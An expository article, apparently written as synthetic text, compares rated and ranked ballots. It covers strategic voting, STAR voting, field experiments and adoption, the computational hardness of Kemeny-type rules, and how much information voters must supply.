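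An election that is vulnerable to strategy can still have a good result. With the ratings as given, a group can often change the winner just by using the whole scale. When every voter used the whole scale, score voting still elected the best candidate in 95.5% of elections. The measure also counts every opportunity for strategy, even those that would require a lot of coordination or do little harm to other voters. It shows that the honest results for score voting don't reliably predict what would happen, but not that the actual results would be poor.

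### STAR voting

STAR voting tries to keep rated ballots while giving voters less reason to exaggerate. Voters give each candidate from 0 to 5 stars. The two candidates with the most stars become finalists, and the one whom more voters rated higher wins. (The name stands for "score then automatic runoff".)

Suppose the 60 voters of the mild majority give A five stars, B four and C none, while the other 40 give B five, C two and A none. B leads with 440 stars to A's 300 and C's 80. In the runoff, each ballot counts as one vote, so A beats B by 60 to 40. The 60 can elect A without exaggerating, but the candidate with less utility wins even though everyone votes honestly. If all 60 had also given B five stars, they would have expressed no preference in the runoff and B would have won.

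Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, compared STAR with other methods in 10,000 simulated electorates, each with six candidates and voters grouped into clusters. The voters saw noisy polls before deciding how to vote. STAR and a version of minimax, which uses only rankings, had the highest efficiency of the methods tested. This result counts against the claim that rated ballots are needed for the best results, and it comes from supporters of STAR. Wolk heads the Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for the method.

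They also measured how much a voter gains by joining others in a strategy. They switched ballots to the strategy one at a time until the winner changed, then calculated how much better off this made the last voter to join. A gain of 100% would mean that the strategy always replaced an average candidate with that voter's favourite.

| Method | Most rewarding strategy | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
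| Plurality | Vote for an acceptable frontrunner instead of the favourite | 14% |
| Approval voting | Approve one frontrunner but not the other | 10% |
| Instant-runoff voting | Rank an acceptable frontrunner above the favourite | 3% |
| STAR | Exaggerate some ratings without changing their order | 2% |
| Minimax version | None of those tested | Negative |

Wolk and colleagues also found that under every method where voters benefited from paying attention to the polls, including plurality, doing so raised efficiency. Strategic voting can therefore lead to better winners if the polls are informative, because supporters of hopeless candidates switch to ones who can win. In Smith's simulation, by contrast, voters concentrated on two arbitrary candidates, and the results became much worse. Under Condorcet rules, strategic voting is disastrous in Smith's model, while voters do better by being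 honest in Wolk and colleagues' later model.

Equal Vote's *STAR Voting and Ranked Choice* quotes an efficiency of 91% to 98% for STAR in Quinn's own simulations, depending on how strategic the voters were. This is a strong result across different kinds of behaviour, but it is weak evidence for simply adding up ratings, because half of STAR's procedure is a majority vote.

### Can honest ratings be in a voter's interest?

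Kim proves that a rule can use strength of preference, reward honesty and still beat every rule based on rankings. Honesty only has to be a voter's best choice on average when everyone else is honest, whereas Gibbard's theorem requires it to be the best choice in every possible situation.

Kim's introductory example has two voters and three options. Each voter values their best option at 1, their worst at 0 and their middle one at a number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. All rankings are equally likely. Here the Borda count is the best rule based on rankings, and it gives the two voters an average total utility of 1.583.

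Under Kim's rule, each voter ranks the options and reports whether the middle one is worth more than 0.71 to them. The middle option gets 0.85 points from a voter who says yes and 0.35 from one who says no, which are its average values among voters who honestly give each answer. The rule raises the average total to 1.625. A planner who knew both voters' exact utilities could reach 1.639, so one extra answer from each voter closes three quarters of the gap left by using rankings alone.

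A voter has no reason to lie about the middle option, because answering yes makes it more likely to win and both other options less likely. A voter who values the middle option at 0.9 gains from this change despite the smaller chance of getting the best option, while a voter who values it at 0.2 loses. Kim set the cut-off at 0.71 so that a voter who values the middle option at exactly that level does equally well with either answer.

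The general theorem requires at least five voters and at least three options. Voters' utilities must be independent and come from the same distribution, and no option may be more popular than another in advance. Under these assumptions, the best rules based on rankings can also be made to reward honesty, so comparing them with rated ballots is fair. With only two options, rated ballots lose their advantage, since no rule that rewards honesty beats the best ordinal one.

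The theorem shows that strategic voting does not always erase the benefit of rated ballots. It is much weaker evidence about elections with polls, because voters who know the frontrunners can exaggerate the difference between them. Kim shows that when two of three options are known to be popular, voters no longer do best by ranking honestly, even under the Borda count. The 2.6% gain in the example is also modest.

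Núñez and Pivato's *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations* proposes another approach. Their rule almost always uses the Borda count, but occasionally it draws one voter and two options at random and elects whichever of the two that voter ranked higher. A dishonest ranking can only hurt the voter in such a draw. Similar checks work for approval voting and rating-based rules.

The method works only if voters think a near-tie is extremely unlikely. If the chance of a random draw is 1% and there are a million voters, each voter's chance of being drawn is 1 in 100 million. A voter who expects a close race could easily think a near-tie is more likely than that. If every voter were equally likely to choose either of two frontrunners, the chance of an exact tie would be about 1 in 1,250.

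### What French voters did with rated ballots

Researchers in France have tested rated ballots during presidential elections by inviting people who had just voted to fill in a second, experimental ballot. During the first round in April 2007, Balinski and Laraki tried majority judgment in three polling stations in Orsay, near Paris. About 1,750 people, nearly three quarters of those who voted there, graded 12 candidates from "excellent" to "to reject".

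The centrist François Bayrou won under majority judgment, although he came third in the official vote at the same polling stations, behind Ségolène Royal and Nicolas Sarkozy. National polls suggested that Bayrou would have beaten either of them in a runoff, so a Condorcet rule would probably have elected him too. The result is therefore better evidence against plurality than for grades over rankings.

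Only about half of the participants gave anyone the top grade. This suggests that people do not automatically exaggerate when they first see a graded ballot. But their grades could not affect who became president, and no campaign had told them how to use the ballot to help their candidate.

In 2012 Antoinette Baujard and colleagues tested *evaluative voting*, another name for score voting, with more than 2,000 participants in Saint-Étienne, Strasbourg and Louvigny. François Hollande, who won the presidency, also came first with rated ballots. The method helped candidates whom many people found acceptable and hurt those with devoted supporters but many opponents, such as Marine Le Pen.

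The researchers gave different voters different scales, including 0, 1, 2 and −1, 0, 1. Adding 1 to every grade turns the second scale into the first, so the choice between them should not affect the order of the candidates. In practice, voters were more reluctant to give the lowest grade when it was −1 than when it was 0, and the effect varied by candidate. Whoever chooses the labels can therefore influence the result of a close election, even if every voter is honest.

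### What cities and countries use

Governments use rated ballots far less than ranked ones. In 2018, Fargo, North Dakota, became the first US city to adopt approval voting, and it first used the method in 2020. State legislators passed a ban in 2023, but Governor Doug Burgum vetoed it. In 2025 his successor, Kelly Armstrong, signed a law banning both approval voting and ranked ballots. That left St. Louis as the only US city to elect its government with approval ballots. It uses them in a primary, and the top two candidates advance to a general election. Missouri banned ranked ballots in 2024 but left this system in place.

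Maine and Alaska have held statewide elections with ranked ballots, and New York City has used them in primaries since 2021. By 2025, around 50 American cities, counties and states had adopted them. But at least 17 states had banned them by the end of that year, and Alaskans came within 1,000 votes of repealing theirs in 2024.

Ranked ballots have been used in national elections for a century. Australia elects its House of Representatives by instant-runoff voting, and Ireland and Malta elect their parliaments with a proportional version called the single transferable vote. The Pacific state of Nauru uses a positional scoring rule, which gives candidates 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

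Rated ballots have a few national and international uses. In Latvia, voters choose a party list and may then mark any candidate on it with a plus or cross out the name. This is score voting on a scale of −1, 0 and 1, but only within a party. In straw polls for secretary-general, members of the UN Security Council mark each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". António Guterres received 13 encouragements and no discouragements in the decisive poll of October 2016. The candidate with the best total does not necessarily win, because any permanent member can veto a candidate.

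Private groups have been more willing to experiment. In January 2022, nearly 400,000 people used majority judgment in an unofficial primary to choose a left-wing candidate for the French presidency. The developers of the Python programming language used STAR for their 2025 steering council election. A participant in the follow-up discussion, *How did you like the SC 2025 election?*, said that members had accepted Quinn's simulations as evidence that STAR works somewhat better than approval voting, and had rejected instant-runoff voting because they thought it produced worse outcomes. The same person expected no difference in practice, because the project's elections are rarely contentious.

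Cardinal methods do not dominate in use. But how widely a method is used is poor evidence of which method chooses the best winners, since plurality is more common than any of the reforms and does badly in nearly every simulation.

### Why ranked ballots spread further

Simplicity cannot explain the pattern. *four levels of voting methods* treats simplicity as one of the two most important qualities of a reform, because people have to understand a method to trust it. Approval voting is the simplest of the reforms, yet when Seattle asked voters in 2022 to choose between it and ranked ballots, about three quarters chose ranked ballots. In 2024, voters in Eugene, Oregon, rejected STAR by roughly two to one.

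Familiarity probably helps campaigners for ranked ballots, who can point to a long record in other countries and to voters who say they cope well. New America's *The Voting Experience* cites exit polls from New York City's first ranked-choice elections, in which 79% of voters said they understood ranked voting extremely or very well. Ranked ballots also suit proportional elections. Portland, Oregon, used the single transferable vote for its council in 2024, and Clelland, Duchin and McCune (2025) found that it stopped any single bloc of like-minded voters from winning all the seats.

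The main objection to rated ballots, which the think tank Sightline has raised, is that approval voting, score voting and STAR all violate *later-no-harm*. This condition requires that supporting a second choice never hurts a voter's first choice. In the running example, the 60 voters can make A lose under approval voting if enough of them also approve B. Instant-runoff voting satisfies the condition because it counts a voter's second choice only after eliminating the first.

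Voters who worry about this may support only one candidate, which turns approval voting back into plurality. When St. Louis first used approval voting for mayor, in March 2021, the four candidates received approvals from 57%, 46%, 39% and 14% of voters. The average was 1.56 approvals per ballot, so at least 44% of voters approved only one candidate. Some of them may have liked only one. Voters who approved more than one still expressed more than plurality would have allowed.

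Wolk and colleagues reply that instant-runoff voting pays for later-no-harm by ignoring information it needs. An example with a left-wing candidate L, a moderate M and a right-wing candidate R shows the problem:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | L, M, R |
| 15 | M, L, R |
| 10 | M, R, L |
| 35 | R, M, L |

M would beat L by 60 to 40 and R by 65 to 35 in one-on-one contests. But M has the fewest first-choice votes, so instant-runoff voting eliminates M first, and L then beats R by 55 to 45. The 35 voters who prefer R could list a second choice without hurting R, but because they all ranked R first, the candidate they like least won. If six of them had ranked M first, R would have been eliminated instead and M would have won.

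According to Wolk and colleagues, no voting method so far that avoids chance both satisfies later-no-harm and always makes it safe for voters to give their favourite full support. They propose comparing how often each problem occurs and how much it matters. Campaigners for STAR have cited a study to argue that instant-runoff voting gives unrepresentative results in about 20% of close elections. Sightline points out that this figure is easily misread as 20% of all elections, and that in practice instant-runoff voting has elected the Condorcet winner much more often than plurality or ordinary runoffs.

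The incentives that Wolk and colleagues measured support their reply for STAR but not for approval voting. The average gain from the most rewarding strategy was 2% under STAR, 3% under instant-runoff voting and 10% under approval voting. A voter who dislikes having to think about frontrunners would therefore have more reason to complain about approval voting than about instant-runoff voting, the ranked method it is meant to improve on.

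## The cost of asking and of computing

Besides the quality of the winners it chooses, a voting method can be judged by how much information voters have to supply and how much computation it takes to work out the result. People easily confuse the two because the rules best known for being slow to compute use rankings. But a rule can need little information from voters and a lot of computation, or the reverse.

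### Working out the winner

Plurality, approval voting, score voting and the Borda count need only one pass over the ballots, in which a program adds the points from each ballot to a total for each option. With a million voters and ten options, this takes at most ten million additions, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second or less. Instant-runoff voting would need up to nine rounds of counting, and majority comparison would need a count for each of the 45 pairs, but both are nearly as quick.

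The rule that John Kemeny proposed in 1959 takes far more work. It looks for the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the voters, where each voter who orders a pair the other way counts as one disagreement. Take Condorcet's majority cycle among 60 voters, in which X beats Y by 33 to 27, Y beats Z by 42 to 18, and Z beats X by 35 to 25. There are six possible rankings:

| Group's ranking | Disagreements over X and Y | Over Y and Z | Over X and Z | Total |
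|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y, Z, X | 33 | 18 | 25 | 76 |
| X, Y, Z | 27 | 18 | 35 | 80 |
| Y, X, Z | 33 | 18 | 35 | 86 |
| Z, X, Y | 27 | 42 | 25 | 94 |
| Z, Y, X | 33 | 42 | 25 | 100 |
| X, Z, Y | 27 | 42 | 35 | 104 |

Kemeny's rule puts Y first. It breaks this cycle by overruling the narrowest majority, the 33 voters who prefer X to Y. When there is a Condorcet winner, the rule always puts it first.

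Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and 20 have about 2.4 billion billion. A computer checking a billion rankings a second would take 77 years to check all the rankings of 20 options. A faster program builds the best order of a large set from the best orders of smaller sets. It examines 1,024 sets for ten options and about a million for 20, but the number of sets still doubles with each added option.

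### What makes a rule hard

Kemeny's problem is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has evidence that is quick to check, where "quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Is there a ranking with at most 76 disagreements?" is in NP because the disagreements in a proposed ranking can be counted quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a quick method.

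John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. With two voters the problem is easy, because either voter's own ranking has the fewest disagreements. By 2001 researchers had shown that it is hard with four voters, but the case of three stayed open for 25 years. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, proved that three are enough, using a construction found by the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proved the same result independently. The problem can therefore be hard even for a panel of three judges if the shortlist is long.

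Madarasi also found that the Kemeny ranking is easy to compute when, for each pair of options, more than two thirds of the voters agree on the order. If more than two thirds rank A over B, and more than two thirds rank B over C, then more than a third do both and so rank A over C. Fewer than two thirds can then rank C over A, so the large majority on that pair must favour A. This rules out cycles, so majority comparison gives the Kemeny ranking. The problem is NP-complete if majorities can be as small as exactly two thirds, as when three voters split 2 to 1 on every pair.

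Finding the winner under Kemeny's rule is harder than answering a question in NP, because it also requires showing that no ranking with a different option on top does better. The problem is among the hardest in a class called Θ₂ᵖ, which contains every problem a computer could solve quickly if it could get the answers to one batch of NP questions.

The same is true of two other rules. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed one in 1876. It elects the option that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring options on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. H. Peyton Young's rule of 1977 elects the option that needs the fewest ballots removed to become the Condorcet winner. On Condorcet's 60 ballots, Y needs 4 swaps, X needs 6 and Z needs 13. Under Young's rule, Y needs 7 ballots removed, X needs 11 and Z needs 25, so both rules elect Y.

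Theorists proved in 1997 and 2003 that finding Dodgson and Young winners is also among the hardest problems in Θ₂ᵖ, so by this measure neither rule is harder than Kemeny's. With three voters, Kemeny's rule stays hard, but the other two become much easier. Under Dodgson's rule, only swaps that raise an option help it, and with 60 options there are at most 60³, or 216,000, ways to raise one option on three ballots. Under Young's rule, there are at most eight sets of ballots to consider.

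### What computers manage in practice

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and real elections are usually much easier. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation*, tested an exact method on about 5,300 real sets of rankings, each with at least 20 options and some with several hundred. On a laptop, the method exceeded the 300-second limit on only four sets.

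Their program first looks for pairs whose order it can settle in advance, which on real data is usually more than 95% of them. It then splits the options into blocks, so that everything in one block comes before everything in the next, and a standard solver orders each block. For 905 sets with between 161 and 700 options, this took 0.4 to 2.2 seconds on average, depending on how much the voters disagreed. A commercial solver with less preparation took 10 to 41 seconds. (These averages leave out sets with the largest blocks, which the commercial solver often could not finish in time.)

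The computation is hardest when there are few voters and they barely agree. In 2,400 simulated elections with 100 options, it ran out of time on only four, each with five voters whose rankings were close to random.

Fast approximations are available for such cases. Phung and Hamel's *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) lists several with guarantees. Ordering the options by Borda count never produces more than five times the fewest possible disagreements, and the Copeland rule never more than four times. *Spearman's footrule* picks the ranking that minimizes the total number of places between each option's position in the group's ranking and its position in each voter's. That total is always between one and two times the number of disagreements, so this ranking has at most twice as many disagreements as the Kemeny ranking.

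Typical errors are much smaller. In simulations with 40 and 50 options, methods that solved small blocks exactly and shuffled the large ones averaged between 0 and 6.4% more disagreements than necessary. But even a small error can change the winner. In Condorcet's cycle, the ranking X, Y, Z has 5% more disagreements than Y, Z, X, but it elects X instead of Y. Approximations are therefore safer for combining long lists, such as search results, than for elections. Most elections have few enough candidates to compute an exact answer.

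### Ranked ballots are not the cause

The Borda count uses the same ballots as Kemeny's rule but needs only one pass through them. Kemeny's rule is slow because the best place for one option depends on where the others go, so a program has to search over complete rankings.

Electing a committee raises the same problem, even when voters only approve candidates rather than rank them. Under *proportional approval voting*, which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in the 1890s, a voter gives a committee 1 point for the first member they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The committee with the most points wins.

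Suppose 60 voters approve the three candidates of one party, 40 approve the three candidates of another, and there are three seats. If the larger party takes all three, the committee gets 60 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 110 points. If it takes two, the committee gets 60 × 1.5 + 40 = 130, and if it takes one, 60 + 40 × 1.5 = 120. The larger party therefore gets two seats. Electing the three most approved candidates would give that party all three.

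A candidate adds less to a committee that already includes others with the same supporters, so a program cannot score the candidates separately. There are about 10.3 billion ways to choose ten members from 50 candidates, and finding the best committee is NP-hard. A program can instead add members one at a time, always taking the candidate who adds the most points. This method is quick and guarantees at least 63% of the highest possible total.

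More detailed information doesn't remove the computational difficulty. A city could know every resident's exact distance from 50 possible library sites and still face an NP-hard problem in choosing the ten that minimize the total distance to the nearest library. Rated ballots are easy to count if the group only needs to add up each option's ratings, as are ranked ballots under a rule such as the Borda count.

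### How much information a ballot holds

The burden of asking is harder to measure. Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) count the *bits* needed to report a ballot, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If all answers are encoded at the same length, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to fill in the ballot, so a ballot with 1,024 possible answers takes 10 bits.

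| Ballot | 3 options | 10 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| One favourite | 1.6 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Approval | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| Full ranking | 2.6 | 21.8 | 525 |
| Five grades | 7.0 | 23.2 | 232 |
| Ratings from 0 to 10 | 10.4 | 34.6 | 346 |

With ten options, a full ranking and a five-grade ballot hold almost the same amount of information. With 12 or more, the ranking holds more, because each added option can go in more places than the one before, while the number of grades stays at five. Neither ballot can always be worked out from the other, since grades allow ties and a ranking does not show how good an option is.

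These figures are for a complete ballot, and some rules need less information if officials question voters in stages. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, worked out how much information voters must send under 11 rules. Plurality needs the least, followed by plurality with a runoff and instant-runoff voting. Approval voting is in the middle, and the Borda, Copeland and ranked pairs rules need the most.

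Finding a Condorcet winner, if there is one, requires less information from voters than approval voting in their ordering, even though the idea is based on rankings. With ten options, voters could hold nine pairwise majority votes, dropping the loser each time. Only the survivor could be a Condorcet winner, and at most eight more votes would check it against the options it has not met. Each voter would provide at most 17 bits, compared with 21.8 for a full ranking. In a public election, however, calling voters back up to 17 times would take far more effort than it saved.

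### Sorting against rating

The number of bits in an answer does not measure the mental effort of giving it. Many papers on rankings start from the claim that people find it harder to give numbers than rankings. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) calls giving numbers "arguably quite demanding", and *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (2026) describes asking for them as error-prone and burdensome, but neither paper measured the effort.

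Ranking options by comparing two at a time can take more judgments than rating them. A voter who rates ten options makes ten judgments, but sorting them can take 22 comparisons, even with the most efficient method. With 100 options, a voter needs 100 ratings but at least 525 comparisons in the worst case. For ranking to take less time in these worst cases, a comparison must be more than twice as fast as a rating when there are ten options, and more than five times as fast when there are 100.

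In the Mechanical Turk experiments, workers finished the comparison tasks faster and with fewer errors, but they judged only the pairs they saw and never had to build a complete ranking. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers took only about 6 to 10% longer when they also named an amount of money. Real voters may save effort by first sorting options roughly into good and bad, which is already a form of grading. The evidence supports asking for a few comparisons, but it gives little reason to think that ranking a long list is easier than rating it.

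### A ranking and a few numbers

A group can ask voters for some numbers without asking for all of them. Amanatidis and colleagues assume that every voter has ranked the options and study how much a few extra questions reduce distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best option's welfare to the winner's.

In one simple method, each voter states a utility for their first choice, and the option with the highest total wins. With ten options, this limits distortion to 10. If the answers add up to T, the winner's total is at least T/10, and no option can be worth more than T because nobody values any option above their favourite. Asking each voter about their top two options lowers the limit to 5.5, and asking about the top five lowers it to 2.8.

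In the election with 60 and 40 voters, two questions are enough to find the best option, since everyone values their last choice at 0. A scores 60 whether the majority is mild or keen. B scores 94 if the majority is mild, which makes B the best option, but only 46 if it is keen, which makes A the best.

For longer lists, it is better to base each question on the earlier answers. Suppose a voter values eight options at 100, 90, 60, 40, 30, 10, 5 and 0, in that order. To find which are worth at least half as much as the favourite, we ask for the value of the first option and get 100. We then ask about the fourth (40, too low), the second (90) and the third (60). The second and third options are therefore worth at least 60, and the method counts both as 60. Repeating the search with lower thresholds gives a rough value for every option that matters. Each search takes about log₂ m questions for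 m options, or roughly seven for 100 options.

| Numbers asked of each voter | Distortion when a rule names a single winner | With 100 options, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| None | Order m² | 10,000 |
| 1 | m | 100 |
| Order log m | Order √m | 10 |
| Twice as many | Order m^(1/3) | 4.6 |
| Order log² m | Constant | Does not grow with m |

Only the first row assumes that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Amanatidis and colleagues also prove that no fixed number of these questions can keep distortion bounded as the list grows.

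The method in the last row saves questions only when the list is long. With ten options, log² m is about 11, so asking for every utility would take no more questions. With 1,000 options, it is about 100, a tenth as many as asking for every utility. The theorem allows some multiple of these figures.

The answers don't need to be exact. If every number is between half and double the true value, or within some other constant factor of it, the orders of magnitude in the table stay the same. The dollar awards in the punitive damages studies were much more erratic than that. The guarantees also require honest answers in a unit that means the same for everyone, since under the one-question method a voter could elect their favourite by answering "a billion".

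Voters can also answer questions such as "Is X worth at least twice as much as Y to you?" About log² m of these questions are again enough to keep distortion constant. Voters don't have to give an absolute number, but this result assumes that each voter's utilities add up to 1.

### Where a few numbers help most

Extra questions are particularly valuable for committees. For example, four villages might get three libraries between them. Ash and Birch are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are Cedar and Dale. If Ash and Birch are 1 km apart and Cedar and Dale are 50 km apart, either Ash or Birch should go without a library. If the distances are swapped, either Cedar or Dale should. The residents' rankings can be identical in both cases, and the wrong choice makes one village's residents travel 50 times as far as necessary. With the same rankings but other distances, that ratio could be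 arbitrarily large.

Pulyassary and Swamy (2025), in *Constant-Factor Distortion Mechanisms for k-Committee Election*, note that no rule using only rankings can bound distortion for committees of two or more in this kind of setting. They found methods that can, by also asking voters a few questions about distances. In one version, the number of questions per voter grows in proportion to log k × log n, for k seats and n voters. Another needs on the order of k² log² n questions in total, so most voters in a large electorate would answer none.

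*Stable matching* pairs people from two groups, such as students and employers, so that no two people would rather have each other than their assigned partners. *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026) reports that one question per person is enough for a distortion of 2. Getting below 2 requires a number of questions that grows with the logarithm of the number of people.

*Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) avoids asking voters about their utilities by combining their rankings with a prediction of those utilities, which might come from past behaviour. The aim is a rule that does well when the prediction is right and still has a guarantee when it is wrong. Relying more on the prediction improves the outcome when the prediction is good but weakens the guarantee.

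### Spending bits on strength instead of order

Amanatidis and colleagues don't count the information voters give in their rankings. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, count everything a voter sends and ask how low distortion can go for a given number of bits. According to Ebadian and colleagues' summary of the results, a distortion of d takes about m/d bits per voter if the rule names a single winner and about m/d³ if it uses a lottery, ignoring logarithmic factors.

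With 1,000 options, a distortion of 5 would take roughly 200 bits per voter, or 8 bits with a lottery. A full ranking takes about 8,500 bits, and the lowest distortion it can guarantee for a single winner is on the order of a million. Most of a long ranking records the order of options that hardly matter to the voter. If a voter's utilities add up to 1, at most ten options can be worth 0.1 or more, so a short message can name them and show roughly how much each is worth.

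The results differ when preferences come from distances, where full rankings are enough to guarantee a distortion of at most 3. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) proves that with m options and b bits from each voter in a single round, a deterministic rule has a distortion of at least (2m − 4)/b − 1. For 100 options and 10 bits, this bound is 18.6. Reducing distortion to 3 would take at least 49 bits per voter, which is less than a tenth of the bits in a full ranking. If voters list only their top ten of the 100 options, distortion is at least 19.

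Pairwise questions show the same pattern. *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons* finds that when each voter answers t of them, the best achievable distortion is of order m/t. A method that asks all its questions in one session can achieve this, which is useful for online consultations, where most people answer only a few questions.

A fair share of the voters must respond, though not all of them. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) proves that with n voters, a rule that doesn't use randomness needs at least 2n/(α + 1) bits in total to guarantee a distortion of at most α, for any α of 3 or more. Suppose two options are 2 km apart and only 20 of 100 voters respond. Those 20 may live almost halfway between the options, and the 80 silent voters next to the loser. The total distance is then about 20 × 1 + 80 × 2 = 180 km to the winner and 20 km to the loser, a ratio of 9. If 50 respond,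 the worst ratio is 3.

Although bits are a good measure of how much data a website has to collect, they are a poor guide to how much voters have to think about. A voter who names the ten best of 1,000 options sends fewer than 80 bits, but may have had to consider all 1,000 to choose them.
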